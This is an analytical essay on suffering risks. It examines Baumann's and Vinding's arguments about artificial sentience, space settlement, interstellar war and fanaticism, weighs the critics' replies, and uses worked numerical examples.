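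Some s-risks are beyond anyone's influence because the universe is expanding, which puts parts of it permanently out of reach. Baumann considers suffering there lamentable but not worth our effort. In a footnote, he mentions that some decision theories imply otherwise, because our choices may be correlated with those of beings in those places. He also groups s-risks by whether they affect humans, other animals or artificial minds. He takes most of his examples from the last two groups, whose suffering he expects people to neglect more.

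### Planets and artificial minds

According to Rozas, the book describes at least two ways suffering could reach an astronomical scale. One is space settlement, which could spread sentient beings throughout the galaxy. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's introduction to s-risks, Baumann writes that the observable universe has more stars than Earth has grains of sand. The other is the creation of artificial minds, which could be very cheap and profitable. For example, experiments on enormous numbers of artificial beings might become the cheapest and most reliable way to get accurate results in some sciences.

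Artificial minds on Earth alone might not be enough to create an s-risk. According to *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025), billions or even trillions of sentient AIs could suffer if people mistook them for unfeeling tools, and many might do monotonous or painful work without rest. But a trillion is only about fourteen times the roughly 70 billion land animals that, by DiGiovanni's estimate, people kill for meat each year. A trillion suffering minds would be terrible, but their total suffering would hardly be thousands of times greater than all present suffering, including that of wild animals, unless each of them suffered far more than an animal does. Reaching the scale Baumann has in mind would probably take many more minds, and settling space would provide the energy and materials to run them.

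This route to astronomical scale depends almost entirely on whether artificial minds can suffer. If they can't, running a trillion of them for a million years adds no suffering. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) likewise confines the risk mostly to cases where AI is conscious, whether or not people believe it is. The paper rates the risk as low rather than zero if AI isn't conscious, because suffering may not require consciousness.

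In *S-Risks with Tobias Baumann*, a Sentientism podcast interview about the book, Baumann says that artificial sentience seems likely to be possible "at least in principle". In his FAQ, he supports this with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace the neurons in a brain one at a time with computer chips that do the same job. If the brain can still feel at the end, then chips can support feeling, and if it can't, it is hard to say when the feeling stopped.

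Someone who thinks feeling depends on living tissue can answer that feeling would fade gradually. Even if the argument succeeds, it concerns a chip-by-chip copy of a brain, and the minds cheap enough to make in large numbers might be quite unlike brains. Baumann also says that several popular theories of consciousness, including integrated information theory, allow for artificial sentience. But proponents of integrated information theory generally think that only machines with the right physical structure could be conscious, and that software on ordinary computers could not.

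Baumann's argument requires only a realistic chance that artificial minds can suffer, because there could be so many of them. He also worries that people would not notice their suffering, since nobody has a reliable way to detect sentience in systems very different from human brains. Baumann points out that s-risks do not require artificial sentience, because people could still spread wild animals to other planets. If machines cannot feel, however, nearly all the suffering in an s-risk of that scale would have to come from living creatures in space.

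### Should factory farming qualify?

Rozas objects that the definition is too restrictive. A sore finger tomorrow is clearly not an s-risk, and suffering throughout the galaxy clearly is, but it is hard to say where the line falls between them. Rozas asks whether the rise of industrial animal farming was an s-risk that came true. By Baumann's definition it was not, as he says in a footnote.

DiGiovanni reports that people killed at least 10 billion land animals for meat in 1970 and about 70 billion in 2020. If the number rose steadily, the total over those fifty years was about two trillion. Factory farming still doesn't count as an s-risk, because the comparison includes wild animals, which far outnumber farmed ones and have lived and died for hundreds of millions of years.

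If an s-risk must exceed all current suffering, nothing that already exists can count as one, because its suffering is part of the current total. People living through a realised s-risk could then correctly say that their world did not contain one. To avoid this, we would have to compare an s-risk with the suffering that existed before it began.

Baumann can set a high bar for s-risks without neglecting suffering that falls below it. In the Sentientism interview, he calls factory farming "a moral catastrophe of incredible scale". His cutoff matters much less than Vinding's threshold for unendurable suffering. Someone who goes by expected value will think a disaster 900 times as large as all past suffering is nine tenths as bad as one 1,000 times as large, whether or not both count as s-risks. The terminology mainly lacks a word for the smaller disasters, and a member of an effective altruism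 forum asked for one in *Question about terminology for lesser x-risks and s-risks*.

Rozas prefers to define s-risks as possible futures that may bring about "substantial amounts of suffering". Factory farming would then qualify, but so would another world war or a large famine, and "substantial" is no easier to define than "astronomical". The looser definition would let people who refuse to act on tiny probabilities work on likelier, less severe s-risks, but they can already do that work without calling it s-risk reduction.

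In a footnote, Rozas also offers a version of the definition for people who think suffering is not the only bad thing. It covers any future that is "highly disvaluable in expectation". If losing a wonderful future counts as disvaluable, human extinction would become an s-risk, and the term would no longer make the distinction Baumann introduced it to make.

### A few bad minutes in a happy galaxy

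Rozas's other objection is that the definition counts total suffering. If we settled the universe and everyone had an amazing life apart from a few minutes of a very mild unpleasant sensation, those minutes would still add up to an astronomical total, given enough people.

To see this, take 10³² people who each have five minutes of discomfort, rated 1 on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10²⁰ creatures have suffered on Earth so far, each for a million minutes (almost two years) at an intensity of 50. Multiplying the number of individuals by minutes and intensity gives:

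- the happy future: 10³² × 5 × 1 = 5 × 10³²
- the past: 10²⁰ × 1,000,000 × 50 = 5 × 10²⁷

The happy future contains a hundred thousand times as much suffering as the past, so it would be a very serious s-risk. Yet a person who lived to 80 would be uncomfortable for only about five minutes in total. A higher estimate of past suffering would not remove the problem, because we could always imagine a larger future population.

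This is a good objection to the definition as Rozas states it, but Rozas leaves out the word "severe", which appears in the passage Knutsson quotes from the book. Five minutes of very mild discomfort is not severe suffering, however many people feel it. If those people still feel good overall during the five minutes, they are not suffering at all in Vinding's sense.

Rozas considers two fixes, averaging well-being and counting only lives in which the bad outweighs the good, and acknowledges that both also have unpalatable implications. Averaging hides too much suffering. If the happy people in Vinding's population score 100 and the tormented score −100, the average is still 99.999998 despite 10²⁴ tormented lives. The table compares the other options and keeps the astronomical threshold for all except Rozas's looser definition.

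| Future | Total suffering | Rozas's looser definition | Only lives with more bad than good | Only unbearable suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory farming at its present scale | no | yes | no | no |
| 10³² happy lives, each with five minutes of mild discomfort | yes | yes | no | no |
| 10³² happy lives and 10²⁴ lives of torment | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 10³² long, happy lives, each with a year of torment | yes | yes | no | yes |
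| 10³² lives of constant but bearable misery | yes | yes | yes | no |

Counting only lives that are bad overall rightly excludes mild discomfort in otherwise good lives, but it also excludes any torment that a person's later happiness is counted as outweighing. Dax Cowart described himself as happy years after his burns, so his 14 months of treatment might not count. People would also disagree about which lives to include, because that depends on how much happiness it takes to outweigh suffering, which Vinding and his critics dispute.

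Counting only severe suffering fits these authors' ethics better. Knutsson and Vinding (2024), in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, say that suffering-focused views are usually concerned with severe suffering, not discomforts. But under this definition, a future in which everyone has one terrible year in a long, happy life is still an s-risk. Some readers will find that as strange as Rozas's example, since many people today would gladly trade their lives for one like that. Vinding would not, because he doubts that the happy years could make up for the torment.

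The last row is the harder case for this repair. If "severe" meant "unbearable", as Vinding's principle about extreme suffering would suggest, a future in which 10³² beings spent their whole lives in misery they could only just endure would not be an s-risk. Baumann's word is looser than Vinding's and can include such a future, but it leaves open how bad suffering must be to count.

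## Would settling space do more harm than good?

Most of Vinding's chapter on s-risks is about space, which he thinks could contain more than ten million times as much suffering as Earth could in the future. Roughly speaking, he says, an s-risk requires only that people settle space on a large scale and care too little about suffering when they do. He finds neither condition far-fetched, because serious projects to settle Mars already exist, and people have often caused a great deal of suffering relative to the resources they had, from genocides to factory farming.

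He also argues that s-risks could come about in many unrelated ways, and that people underestimate how quickly such chances add up. If ten independent scenarios each have a 2 percent chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 18 percent. But his scenarios are not fully independent, because nearly all of them require large-scale space settlement. If that never happens, more scenarios add little to the total risk.

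Vinding also leaves out the condition that the settled regions must contain enough beings who can suffer. His own example is factory farming in space, but in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (2023), the philosopher Joseph Gottlieb thinks raising chickens, pigs and cows in a space colony would be so impractical that settlers would have a strong incentive to perfect cultured meat. If Gottlieb is right, and if machines cannot feel, even careless settlers might cause much less suffering than Vinding fears.

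Vinding does not claim that an s-risk is close to the most likely outcome, but even a 1 percent chance of ten million times Earth's future suffering amounts to 100,000 times Earth's future suffering in expectation.

### The astronomical atrocity problem

Suppose that settlement goes very well and leads to Vinding's future population of 10³² people, nearly all of them extremely happy but 10²⁴ of them in extreme suffering. Vinding asks whether any amount of good could justify such a future, and calls this the "astronomical atrocity problem". He compares it to the old problem of why a benevolent God would allow so much suffering on Earth, except that benevolent people would have to explain why they allowed vastly more.

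Classical utilitarians would almost certainly welcome this future, because the happy outnumber the tormented by about a hundred million to one. Other people give suffering more weight than happiness, but at a fixed exchange rate. Gottlieb describes a test by David Althaus in which people find their own rate by deciding how many people would have to live in a utopia before they were willing to create a world where 100 others suffer extremely. Someone who answers "a million" has an exchange rate of 10,000 to 1, and must still approve of Vinding's future. To reject it, they would have to answer with a number above ten billion, more people than are alive today.

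If happiness offsets suffering at a fixed rate, only the proportion of sufferers matters, so anyone who accepts this mix of lives for one planet must also accept it for a galaxy. The number of lives matters too if happiness has diminishing returns, as in the earlier square-root example.

Size also matters to someone who thinks that suffering cannot be outweighed once there is enough of it. Vinding gives the example of a threshold at the intense, lifelong suffering of 10²⁰ beings. The future he describes contains ten thousand times that much. He attributes a view of this type to Mayerfeld and distinguishes it from his own principle, under which even one victim's suffering cannot be outweighed if it is sufficiently intense.

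The table shows whether someone holding each view would create the population, assuming that suffering below the threshold of 10²⁰ lives counts the same as happiness.

| View | 8 billion people, 80 of them tormented | 10³² people, 10²⁴ of them tormented |
|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | yes | yes |
| Fixed rate of 10,000 to 1 | yes | yes |
| Fixed rate of a billion to 1 | no | no |
| Diminishing returns on happiness (square root) | yes | no |
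| Threshold at 10²⁰ lives of torment | yes | no |
| Vinding's principle about extreme suffering | no | no |

The two views on which size matters have an awkward consequence. Vinding's future could consist of about 10²² separate worlds, each with 8 billion people of whom 80 are tormented. Someone who believes in diminishing returns would approve of any one of these worlds on its own but condemn all of them together. Whether it was right to create another would depend on how many already existed, perhaps in galaxies that its inhabitants could never contact. A defender can answer that diminishing returns implies exactly this, but people in the newest world might wonder why such distant strangers should affect the value of their lives.

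Vinding warns against concluding that enough happiness can make up for astronomical torment just because most of us have had a mildly unpleasant experience that was worth it. That inference goes from discomfort to agony, and from one person's choice about their own life to a trade between different people. He concludes that, ideally, we should not settle space, at least not for the sake of creating happiness.

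The problem is hardest when the only alternative is an empty universe. If settlers could rescue the 10²⁴ and keep everyone else happy, people with any of these views would want them to. Vinding also points out that people can worry about s-risks without finding the problem compelling, because in some possible futures suffering would predominate on any measure.

### Would settlers go to war?

Vinding thinks a settled universe would probably be much less happy than this. One of his reasons is an argument by the political scientist Daniel Deudney and the author Émile Torres, who was then publishing as Phil Torres, that settlers would live in lasting insecurity and war. Torres published the argument in the journal *Futures* in 2018 and summarised it the same year in Nautilus. It runs roughly as follows:

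1. Settlers on different worlds will evolve apart, alter their own bodies and minds, and develop different languages, beliefs and institutions. They will struggle to understand or trust one another, and some may doubt that others can feel pain.
2. Groups that don't trust each other arm themselves for defence. Their neighbours may take this for preparation to attack and arm themselves too, even if everyone wants peace.
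3. On Earth, a government can stop such a spiral by enforcing the law, but space is too big to govern. A message to a planet 20 light years away takes 20 years, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light takes about 80.
4. Threats of retaliation won't keep the peace either. With so many groups about, a victim may be unable to tell who attacked, and new weapons may overwhelm any defence.
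5. Even a peaceful group may therefore strike first, out of fear that a neighbour will attack it one day.

The point about distance has some historical support. Gottlieb cites an estimate, based on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, that a government can function only if messages take no more than about three months to arrive. Mars is well within that limit, but a message to the nearest star beyond the Sun would take at least 4.2 years.

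In *Dark Skies* (2020), Deudney also warns that equipment for deflecting asteroids could be used to steer them towards Earth, and that expansion into space could encourage totalitarian rule and weaken restraints on dangerous technology. According to *Should We Boldly Go?*, a review of the book in Law & Liberty, he favours more limited space programmes directed at problems on Earth.

The main published criticism of Torres is *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, by the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković (2018). He argues that interstellar war would hardly ever be worthwhile. An attacker would have to send forces across enormous distances, while the defenders could see them coming, concentrate their forces and, if desperate, destroy whatever the attacker had come for. Anyone who wanted more resources could go to one of the billions of undefended stars instead. Fanatics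 might still want to impose their beliefs, but broadcasting those beliefs would take far fewer resources than a war.

Ćirković also objects that Torres treats a colony on Mars and the settlement of distant galaxies as the same. Messages within the solar system take minutes or hours, so the argument is weakest for the settlements people are most likely to build first. He is especially scornful of Torres's suggestion that future weapons might destroy whole galaxies. A weapon that scattered the stars of the Milky Way would need the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns, and it would take tens or hundreds of millions of years to work.

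These are good answers to the fear of wars of conquest, but Torres also worries about wars that start from fear. A group that only wants to remove a threat has no use for its neighbour's resources, and redirecting an asteroid takes much less energy than destroying a galaxy. Still, a first strike between stars would be risky, because the weapon might take decades to arrive, and by then the intended victims might have spread to other worlds, from which they could retaliate.

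The philosopher John Danaher, in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), doubts that the fear would arise at all. People fight when they compete for scarce resources and live close enough to threaten each other, and isolated colonies would do neither. He asks why he should care what neighbours 200 light years away are doing. He also notes that, read most carefully, Torres's argument shows only that we could not rule out a catastrophic war, not that one is likely. Vinding himself says it is "by no means certain" that Deudney and Torres are right.

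Some of Ćirković's other replies are more speculative. He expects our distant descendants to lose the aggression that natural selection gave us, and illustrates this with a society of uploaded minds from a science fiction novel. He is more convincing when he says that people will also modify themselves and grow apart on Earth, where enemies can reach one another far more easily. Any fair test of the argument has to compare a settled universe with a future in which everyone stays on Earth. In a review of *Dark Skies* (2023), Peter McCluskey complains that Deudney gives little support for predicting that his own policies would turn out better.

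A war that killed everyone instantly, however likely, would be an existential catastrophe but might involve too little suffering to be an s-risk. Deudney's claim that expansion makes extinction more likely therefore matters most to people who want humanity to survive. For Vinding's purposes, a very long conflict among huge populations, with captives, reprisals and threats, would be worse.

In *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), written during an internship at the Center for Reducing Suffering, Caleb Peppiatt argues for waiting even if war is unlikely. He says we should not take a step if it meets four conditions: it is effectively irreversible, it carries a non-negligible risk of catastrophe, we cannot yet reliably prevent that catastrophe, and we could postpone the step without giving up comparable benefits. He thinks that founding self-sufficient, autonomous colonies and seeding other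 planets with life meet all four.

The last condition is the easiest to dispute. Gottlieb points out that colonies could survive many disasters that would wipe out everyone on Earth, so waiting has a downside for anyone who values humanity's survival. If pressed, he would say we should settle space, though he is not very confident. Waiting may also have a downside for people who care only about suffering, if beings already in space need help.

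### What if others are already suffering?

The 2021 reviewer of Vinding's book found his case against settling space convincing at first, but objected that it ignored extraterrestrial life. Other planets may have animals that starve and eat each other alive. They may also have intelligent species with their own wars and atrocities, or civilisations that are already spreading suffering from star to star. All of this would continue if humans stayed on Earth. The reviewer thought any suffering that human settlers might add would be tiny by comparison, so settling space would be worthwhile for even a small chance of ending the rest.

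This is a serious objection, because someone who wants to minimise suffering cannot ignore it just because it is far away. But whether settlement would help depends on how much suffering there is within reach, how likely settlers are to relieve it, and how much they might add. Suppose that life on reachable planets will suffer 100 units if we leave it alone. Settlers have a 10 percent chance of relieving half of this, and a 5 percent chance of causing 1,000 new units. In expectation:

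- suffering relieved: 0.1 × 50 = 5
- suffering added: 0.05 × 1,000 = 50

Settlement then makes things worse. If life on those planets will instead experience 10,000 units of suffering, settlers can expect to relieve 500 and still add only 50, so they should go.

Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, since nobody has found life beyond Earth. Such life could be common but almost all too far away to reach. Human settlers could also create far more suffering than wildlife ever would, if artificial minds can suffer. Wild animals live on the surfaces of planets, and Earth's surface catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, while settlers might capture most of a star's energy and use it to run such minds.

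The reviewer also assumes that settlers would want to help. People today do very little for wild animals on Earth, and some might want to take wildlife to other planets for its own sake. Even well-meaning settlers would need to understand alien bodies and minds well enough not to make matters worse. Peppiatt devotes a chapter to disputing the idea that humanity could reliably relieve extraterrestrial suffering.

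The argument is stronger if other civilisations are expanding, because they could cause as much suffering as we could. Ćirković makes a similar point against Torres, whose argument assumes that no other species can spread through space. If we stay at home, another species may fill the galaxy with its own values, and it might cause as much suffering as we would, or more. But it might also cause less, so anyone who wants humans to settle the galaxy first needs some reason to think that we would be kinder than our rivals.

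The reviewer supported the case for settling space by citing a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which some civilisations, which he calls "grabby aliens", expand through space and take over ever larger regions. The reviewer inferred that we are probably an early civilisation and that quite possibly no grabby aliens exist yet, which would give humanity a unique chance to spread peace and happiness first. One of the model's creators corrected this in the comments, explaining that the model implies many such civilisations exist right now, but too far away for their light to have reached us.

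The correction means that there may be more suffering elsewhere than the reviewer supposed, but it also makes a rescue harder. In the model, much of the space that humans leave empty will eventually belong to other civilisations. By settling it, we would mostly be replacing their use of it with ours, so the effect on suffering would depend on how the two differ. We would also have powerful civilisations at our borders, and trying to end suffering inside their territory might mean fighting them.

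Settlement could still wait. If alien animals have suffered for hundreds of millions of years, another few centuries would add comparatively little suffering, and people could use the time to find out whether such animals exist and to become more likely to help them. A long delay would be riskier if rivals were expanding towards us. So the objection gives suffering-focused readers a reason not to rule out settlement forever, but a poor reason to start before humanity cares much more about suffering than it does now.

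### Who goes if the compassionate stay at home?

Vinding thinks settling space is probably very bad in expectation, but he warns against opposing it dogmatically. If settlement is unavoidable, he wants people who care about suffering to do it. A campaign that persuaded only them to stay on Earth would leave space to everyone else, which he thinks could be astronomically bad.

Suppose ten groups each plan to settle a tenth of the galaxy. Five are compassionate and will cause 1 unit of suffering each, and five are careless and will cause 100 each.

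| What happens | Total suffering |
|---|---|
| All ten groups go | 5 × 1 + 5 × 100 = 505 |
| The compassionate groups stay at home and their regions remain empty | 5 × 100 = 500 |
| The compassionate groups stay at home and the careless ones take their regions | 10 × 100 = 1,000 |

Persuading the compassionate groups to stay prevents 5 units at best and adds 495 at worst. The result would be different if even compassionate settlers caused much suffering, or if their example or technology helped careless groups follow. Even without a campaign against settlement, compassionate groups might fall behind their rivals because they would stop to consider the harm they might do.

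Tomasik, whom Vinding cites on this point, also expects space settlement to increase total suffering, but he advises against opposing other people's dreams of going into space. Many people care deeply about those dreams, so he would rather work to make a future in space go well if it happens.

The warning is not an argument against restraint that binds everyone, such as an enforceable treaty, because that would keep the careless groups at home too. But the treaty would have to stop the groups least willing to sign it, and do so before they left. Deudney himself says large-scale expansion would be very hard to stop once it had begun.

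## Why plan for the worst futures instead of the likely ones?

Neither Vinding nor Baumann claims that astronomical suffering is the most likely future. Their case for planning against it depends on three premises, which Baumann set out in his 2020 essay and took up again, one chapter each, in *Avoiding the Worst*:

- Longtermism: we should focus on improving the long-term future, not on helping those alive now or soon.
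- Suffering focus: avoiding severe suffering should come before other goals, such as a flourishing future for humanity.
- Worst-case focus: the most effective way to reduce expected future suffering is to prevent particularly bad outcomes.

Baumann treats each premise as a matter of degree and endorses moderate versions of all three. Someone who accepts the first two but not the third would still work on future suffering, though they might try to eliminate it from a fairly good future.

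### Can people today affect the far future?

The main objection to the first premise is that we may be unable to predictably affect distant centuries. Later people can reverse what we do, and they may understand their problems better than we can. Baumann also considers the subtler worry that the larger the future is, the more people will help to shape it, so each person's share of the influence shrinks as the stakes grow.

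Suppose that *N* people, counting everyone from now on, have equal control over a future containing *N* lives. A larger *N* means more lives at stake but a smaller share of control for each person, so each controls one life's worth of the outcome whether *N* is ten billion or 10³². Baumann grants that these two effects may cancel out exactly, unless we are in an exceptional position.

In a footnote he gives a reason to think we are. If the future is vast, almost everyone in it will live after us, so we can influence them but not vice versa. Today's population is also tiny compared with an interstellar civilisation, which makes it a bottleneck. Suppose only a millionth of how the future goes depends on ten billion people living around now, and 10³² lives are at stake. Each person then controls 10⁻⁶ ÷ 10¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁶ of the outcome, or 10¹⁶ lives.

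But medieval peasants also lived before us, and few of them had much effect on how we live. Baumann's reply works only if some of what people decide now will last. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi give a reason to think it might. Their summary, Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, says that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in during the coming century, and that people could influence what gets locked in. If so, later decision-makers will be less able to undo our choices. If nothing gets locked in, the estimate of a millionth may be far too high.

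Baumann returned to the problem in the Future of Life Institute's *Tobias Baumann on Artificial Sentience and Reducing the Risk of Astronomical Suffering*, a podcast interview about the book's subject. He said that Enlightenment philosophers who wrote about democracy and the rule of law could reasonably expect that spreading these ideas would do good, and that they were right. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks long-term influence is impossible, but we remember these writers partly because their ideas won. Baumann himself made a similar point, that Jesus probably looked to his contemporaries like one preacher among many.

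The host, Gus Docker, asked whether it would be better to work on nearer problems, where people soon find out if they have succeeded and can learn from that. Baumann doubted that the lessons would carry over. A campaigner for an animal welfare law learns whether the law passes, but not much about how to reduce suffering in the distant future.

Someone who sees no good way to act now could save and invest their money until a better opportunity comes along, which Baumann calls a particularly robust strategy. It still depends on whether the people who eventually spend the money share the saver's aims. He also suggests a middle course of trying to improve the state of civilisation one or two centuries from now and hoping that the benefits last. According to Rozas, the book's answer to the worry that later agents will undo our efforts is that early work in such a neglected area is very likely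 to be effective. Neglect may well make early progress easier, but it doesn't make the results last.

### Will there be enough suffering to justify the focus?

Putting suffering first is partly a moral choice, which Vinding defends earlier, and partly a bet about where effort will achieve most. Optimists expect little suffering to remain because technology should make it easier to get what we want without hurting anyone, few people cause harm for its own sake, and the world has improved by many measures. Baumann considers this weak evidence because we know so little about the future, and because the picture looks worse once we include animals. Factory farming grew rapidly in the same decades that human lives improved. He thinks cultured meat may well make factory farming obsolete within a century, but he still sees the practice as a bad sign for how people might treat artificial minds.

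Baumann also thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether the future will contain more happiness than suffering. Suppose it will contain 1,000 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and a donor can either add one unit of happiness or prevent two of suffering. A classical utilitarian should prevent the suffering, even though the future will contain far more happiness. On the other hand, a future full of suffering might be one that nobody today can improve.

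### Three possible futures

Baumann explains the worst-case focus by comparing three futures. In the first, better technology and moral standards have ended severe suffering. In the second, there is about as much suffering as now, because factory farms or something like them still exist and people have not done enough for wild animals. In the third, an s-risk has happened. The worst-case focus is the claim that preventing the third future matters most, even though it is less likely than the second, because it would be so much worse.

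Whether this is true depends on the numbers. Suppose the first future contains no suffering and the second contains 1 unit. If a campaign against factory farming could shift one percentage point of probability from the second future to the first, it would prevent 0.01 units of suffering in expectation. A rival project tries to turn the third future into the second. The table uses invented figures to show how much of the s-risk the rival project would have to remove to do as much good.

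| Chance of the third future | Suffering in the third future | Expected suffering from the third future | Share of the risk the project must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | about 1 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | about 0.001 percent |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | removing all of it would not be enough |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 | about 1 percent |

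The worst-case project wins in the second row unless it is almost completely useless, and it cannot win in the third. In the other two rows, the result depends on whether anyone knows how to remove a hundredth of the risk. Baumann concedes in a footnote that s-risks may be far harder to reduce than suffering on a smaller scale. In an earlier essay, *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, he suggests one reason: some scenarios may contain so much suffering because it is hard to prevent in them.

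Baumann's argument differs from simply preparing for the worst because it needs at least a rough probability, which is in the first column of the table. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* explains that when people can imagine the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them, they are tempted to follow the maximin rule and eliminate the worst case. Someone who followed that rule would ignore the first column.

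### How likely is an s-risk?

Rozas reports that the book puts the probability of s-risks at one in a thousand or higher, but mentions no calculation behind the figure. Nobody could estimate it from past records, because nothing on this scale has ever happened. The figure is best read as Baumann's judgement that the risk is not negligible.

Vinding's reasons for taking the risk seriously, described earlier, are not independent of Baumann's, because he drew heavily on one of Baumann's essays for them. One reason was that many unlikely routes can add up to a sizeable risk. Vinding quotes a warning from Althaus and Gloor that people badly misjudge such combinations. People may rate the chance that at least one of several events will happen as lower than the chance of one of those events alone, although it can't be lower.

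The earlier example of ten routes left out the condition that nearly all of them share, which is large-scale space settlement. Suppose settlement has a 10 percent chance and, if it happens, each of ten routes has a 0.1 percent chance of leading to an s-risk:

- chance of at least one route, given settlement: 1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.01
- overall chance: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

These modest assumptions are enough to reach the book's minimum. Ninety more routes of the same kind would raise the overall chance to almost 1 percent, but no number of routes could raise it above 10 percent, the chance of settlement. Baumann thinks that vast numbers of sentient beings could also exist on Earth alone, which would raise that limit. A longer list of routes is not always evidence of a greater risk, because someone can lengthen it by describing one scenario in two ways.

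### How much of the suffering is in the tail?

Possible futures vary more than a division into three kinds suggests. Many are worse than the present but far better than one in which torment fills a galaxy, and the case for concentrating on the very worst depends on how expected suffering is distributed across all of them.

Some quantities, such as adult height, have almost no extreme values. The tallest 1 percent of adults have only slightly more than 1 percent of the total height. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are rare but so large that they make up much of the total. A standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an outcome is at least *x* times as bad as the mildest one is 1/*x*ᵃ. A smaller index *a* means a heavier tail. If *a* is greater than 1, the worst fraction *p* of outcomes accounts for *p*^(1−1/*a*) of the total. When *a* is 2, the worst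 1 percent accounts for 0.01^(1/2), or 10 percent.

In his essay on worst-case outcomes, Baumann says a lognormal distribution is a plausible model for future suffering. This distribution arises when many independent factors, such as how far powerful groups cooperate and what values they have, multiply. Its spread depends on σ. A future one standard deviation worse than the median on a logarithmic scale is about 2.7 times as bad as the median if σ is 1, and about 7.4 times as bad if σ is 2.

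The following figures are only illustrations, because nobody has measured *a* or σ for future suffering.

| Distribution | Share of suffering in the worst 1 percent | Share in the worst 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto, *a* = 1.16 | 53 percent | 73 percent |
| Pareto, *a* = 2 | 10 percent | 32 percent |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 9 percent | 39 percent |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 37 percent | 76 percent |

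One test Baumann proposes is whether the worst 1 percent of futures contain more than half of all expected suffering. Only the first row passes, so a fairly small change in an unknown number can decide whether the worst futures account for most of the expected suffering.

Baumann looks for guidance in other fields. War deaths roughly follow a Pareto distribution, so it makes sense to worry most about the largest wars. Police forces spend a good part, but not all, of their budgets on the worst crimes. Hardly anyone prepares for an earthquake that would kill half of humanity. Future suffering might be more extreme than any of these, because most futures probably contain almost none of the suffering that is physically possible. But Baumann is not convinced that the range is much wider than for wars, and he thinks it very unlikely that anyone will carry out threats on an enormous scale. He concludes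 that worst cases deserve a significant share of resources, with the rest going to other outcomes.

This conclusion depends on comparing how much suffering we should expect from different states of civilisation, given what we know now. The actual amounts may vary far more, if only because we don't know how big the universe is. He admits that the worst outcomes are more likely to dominate if we compare actual amounts, but thinks that comparison is less useful for deciding what to do.

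Even if the distribution of suffering has a very heavy tail, that might not justify concentrating on a few scenarios. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* illustrates this with word counts. In a well-known collection of American English texts, "the" accounts for about 7 percent of all the words and "of" for 3.5 percent. Half of the text consists of only 135 different words, or 0.27 percent of the vocabulary, but someone who tried to prevent 135 different sources of suffering would have a very broad agenda. Likewise, the richest 1 percent of Americans owned 35 percent of the country's wealth in 2007, but they numbered more than three million and had made their money in many different industries.

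The essay adds that work that reduces many sources of suffering a little may achieve more than work on the worst few. Such work is also safer when nobody knows which sources are the worst. These examples show only that a broad strategy can be best. If a single source did account for 7 percent of future suffering and preventing it took few resources, that would be the place to start.

### Is this fanaticism?

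Rozas objects that Baumann overlooks fanaticism throughout the book. If we judge by expected value and outcomes can be bad without limit, then an s-risk with any probability above zero should be our top priority, provided it would be terrible enough. According to Rozas, Baumann endorses this view, which most people find very hard to accept.

That does not match what Baumann wrote before the book or said after it. In 2020, he warned of a "fine line" between taking expected values seriously and Pascalian reasoning, named after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of heaven is worth betting on. He favoured a moderate focus on worst cases and considered work on s-risks valuable, but not "orders of magnitude more valuable than other work". In the Future of Life Institute interview, he agreed that people who reason this way risk becoming fanatical, and said he would not disregard the short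 term. Rozas may still be right that the book leaves this problem out.

A preference for moderation doesn't solve the problem either. In the second row of the table of futures, the s-risk accounts for 1,000 units of expected suffering, compared with 1 unit in a world like ours. Someone who strictly follows expected value can still give to other causes if the good s-risk projects can't use more money, or if nobody knows what would work. But a large enough catastrophe would outweigh those reasons too. To reject that conclusion on principle, Baumann would have to depart from expected value at some point. He comes closest when he discusses "cluster thinking", which means weighing many separate arguments instead of relying on one chain of reasoning. That gives him a reason to discount speculative arguments, but no rule for how much to discount them.

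His estimate of one in a thousand is a better defence, because that is not a tiny probability. People insure against less likely losses, and nobody calls them fanatics. But the chance that one person will make a difference is tiny. If a donation removes a billionth of a one-in-a-thousand risk, the donor has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing the catastrophe. So a donor may face the problem of fanaticism even though humanity as a whole does not.

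Rozas concedes that no good alternative to expected value avoids fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why one is so hard to find. They call a theory "reckless" if, for example, it ranks 100 more years of happy life below a one-in-a-trillion chance of a vastly longer one. A "timid" theory avoids this, but only because at some point no finite increase in a payoff can make up for a slightly lower probability of getting it.

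A series of swaps shows the difficulty. Someone who is certain to spare one person from torture could exchange that for a 99 percent chance of sparing ten people, then a 98 percent chance of sparing a hundred, each time giving up a hundredth of the remaining probability to help ten times as many. Every swap looks worthwhile, but after about 2,750 of them the chance of helping anyone is one in a trillion. Anyone who refuses to end up there must reject at least one swap or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Rozas's objection is therefore a problem for almost everyone who has to compare small chances, including people who have never heard of s-risks.

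### What if we are allowed to be cautious?

Another reason some philosophers reject expected value is that it leaves no room for caution. Most people think it reasonable to take 30 units of something good for certain over an even chance of 100 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 50 on average. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) asks what happens if we treat humanity's future with the same caution, giving more weight to the worst outcomes and less to the best.

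In his model, a long happy future is worth 10¹⁹ units and a long miserable one −10¹⁹, so he counts happiness and suffering equally. He assumes the happy future is a hundred times more likely than the miserable one. The remaining possibilities are a mediocre future, which is by far the most likely, and extinction within a century, which has a 1 percent chance.

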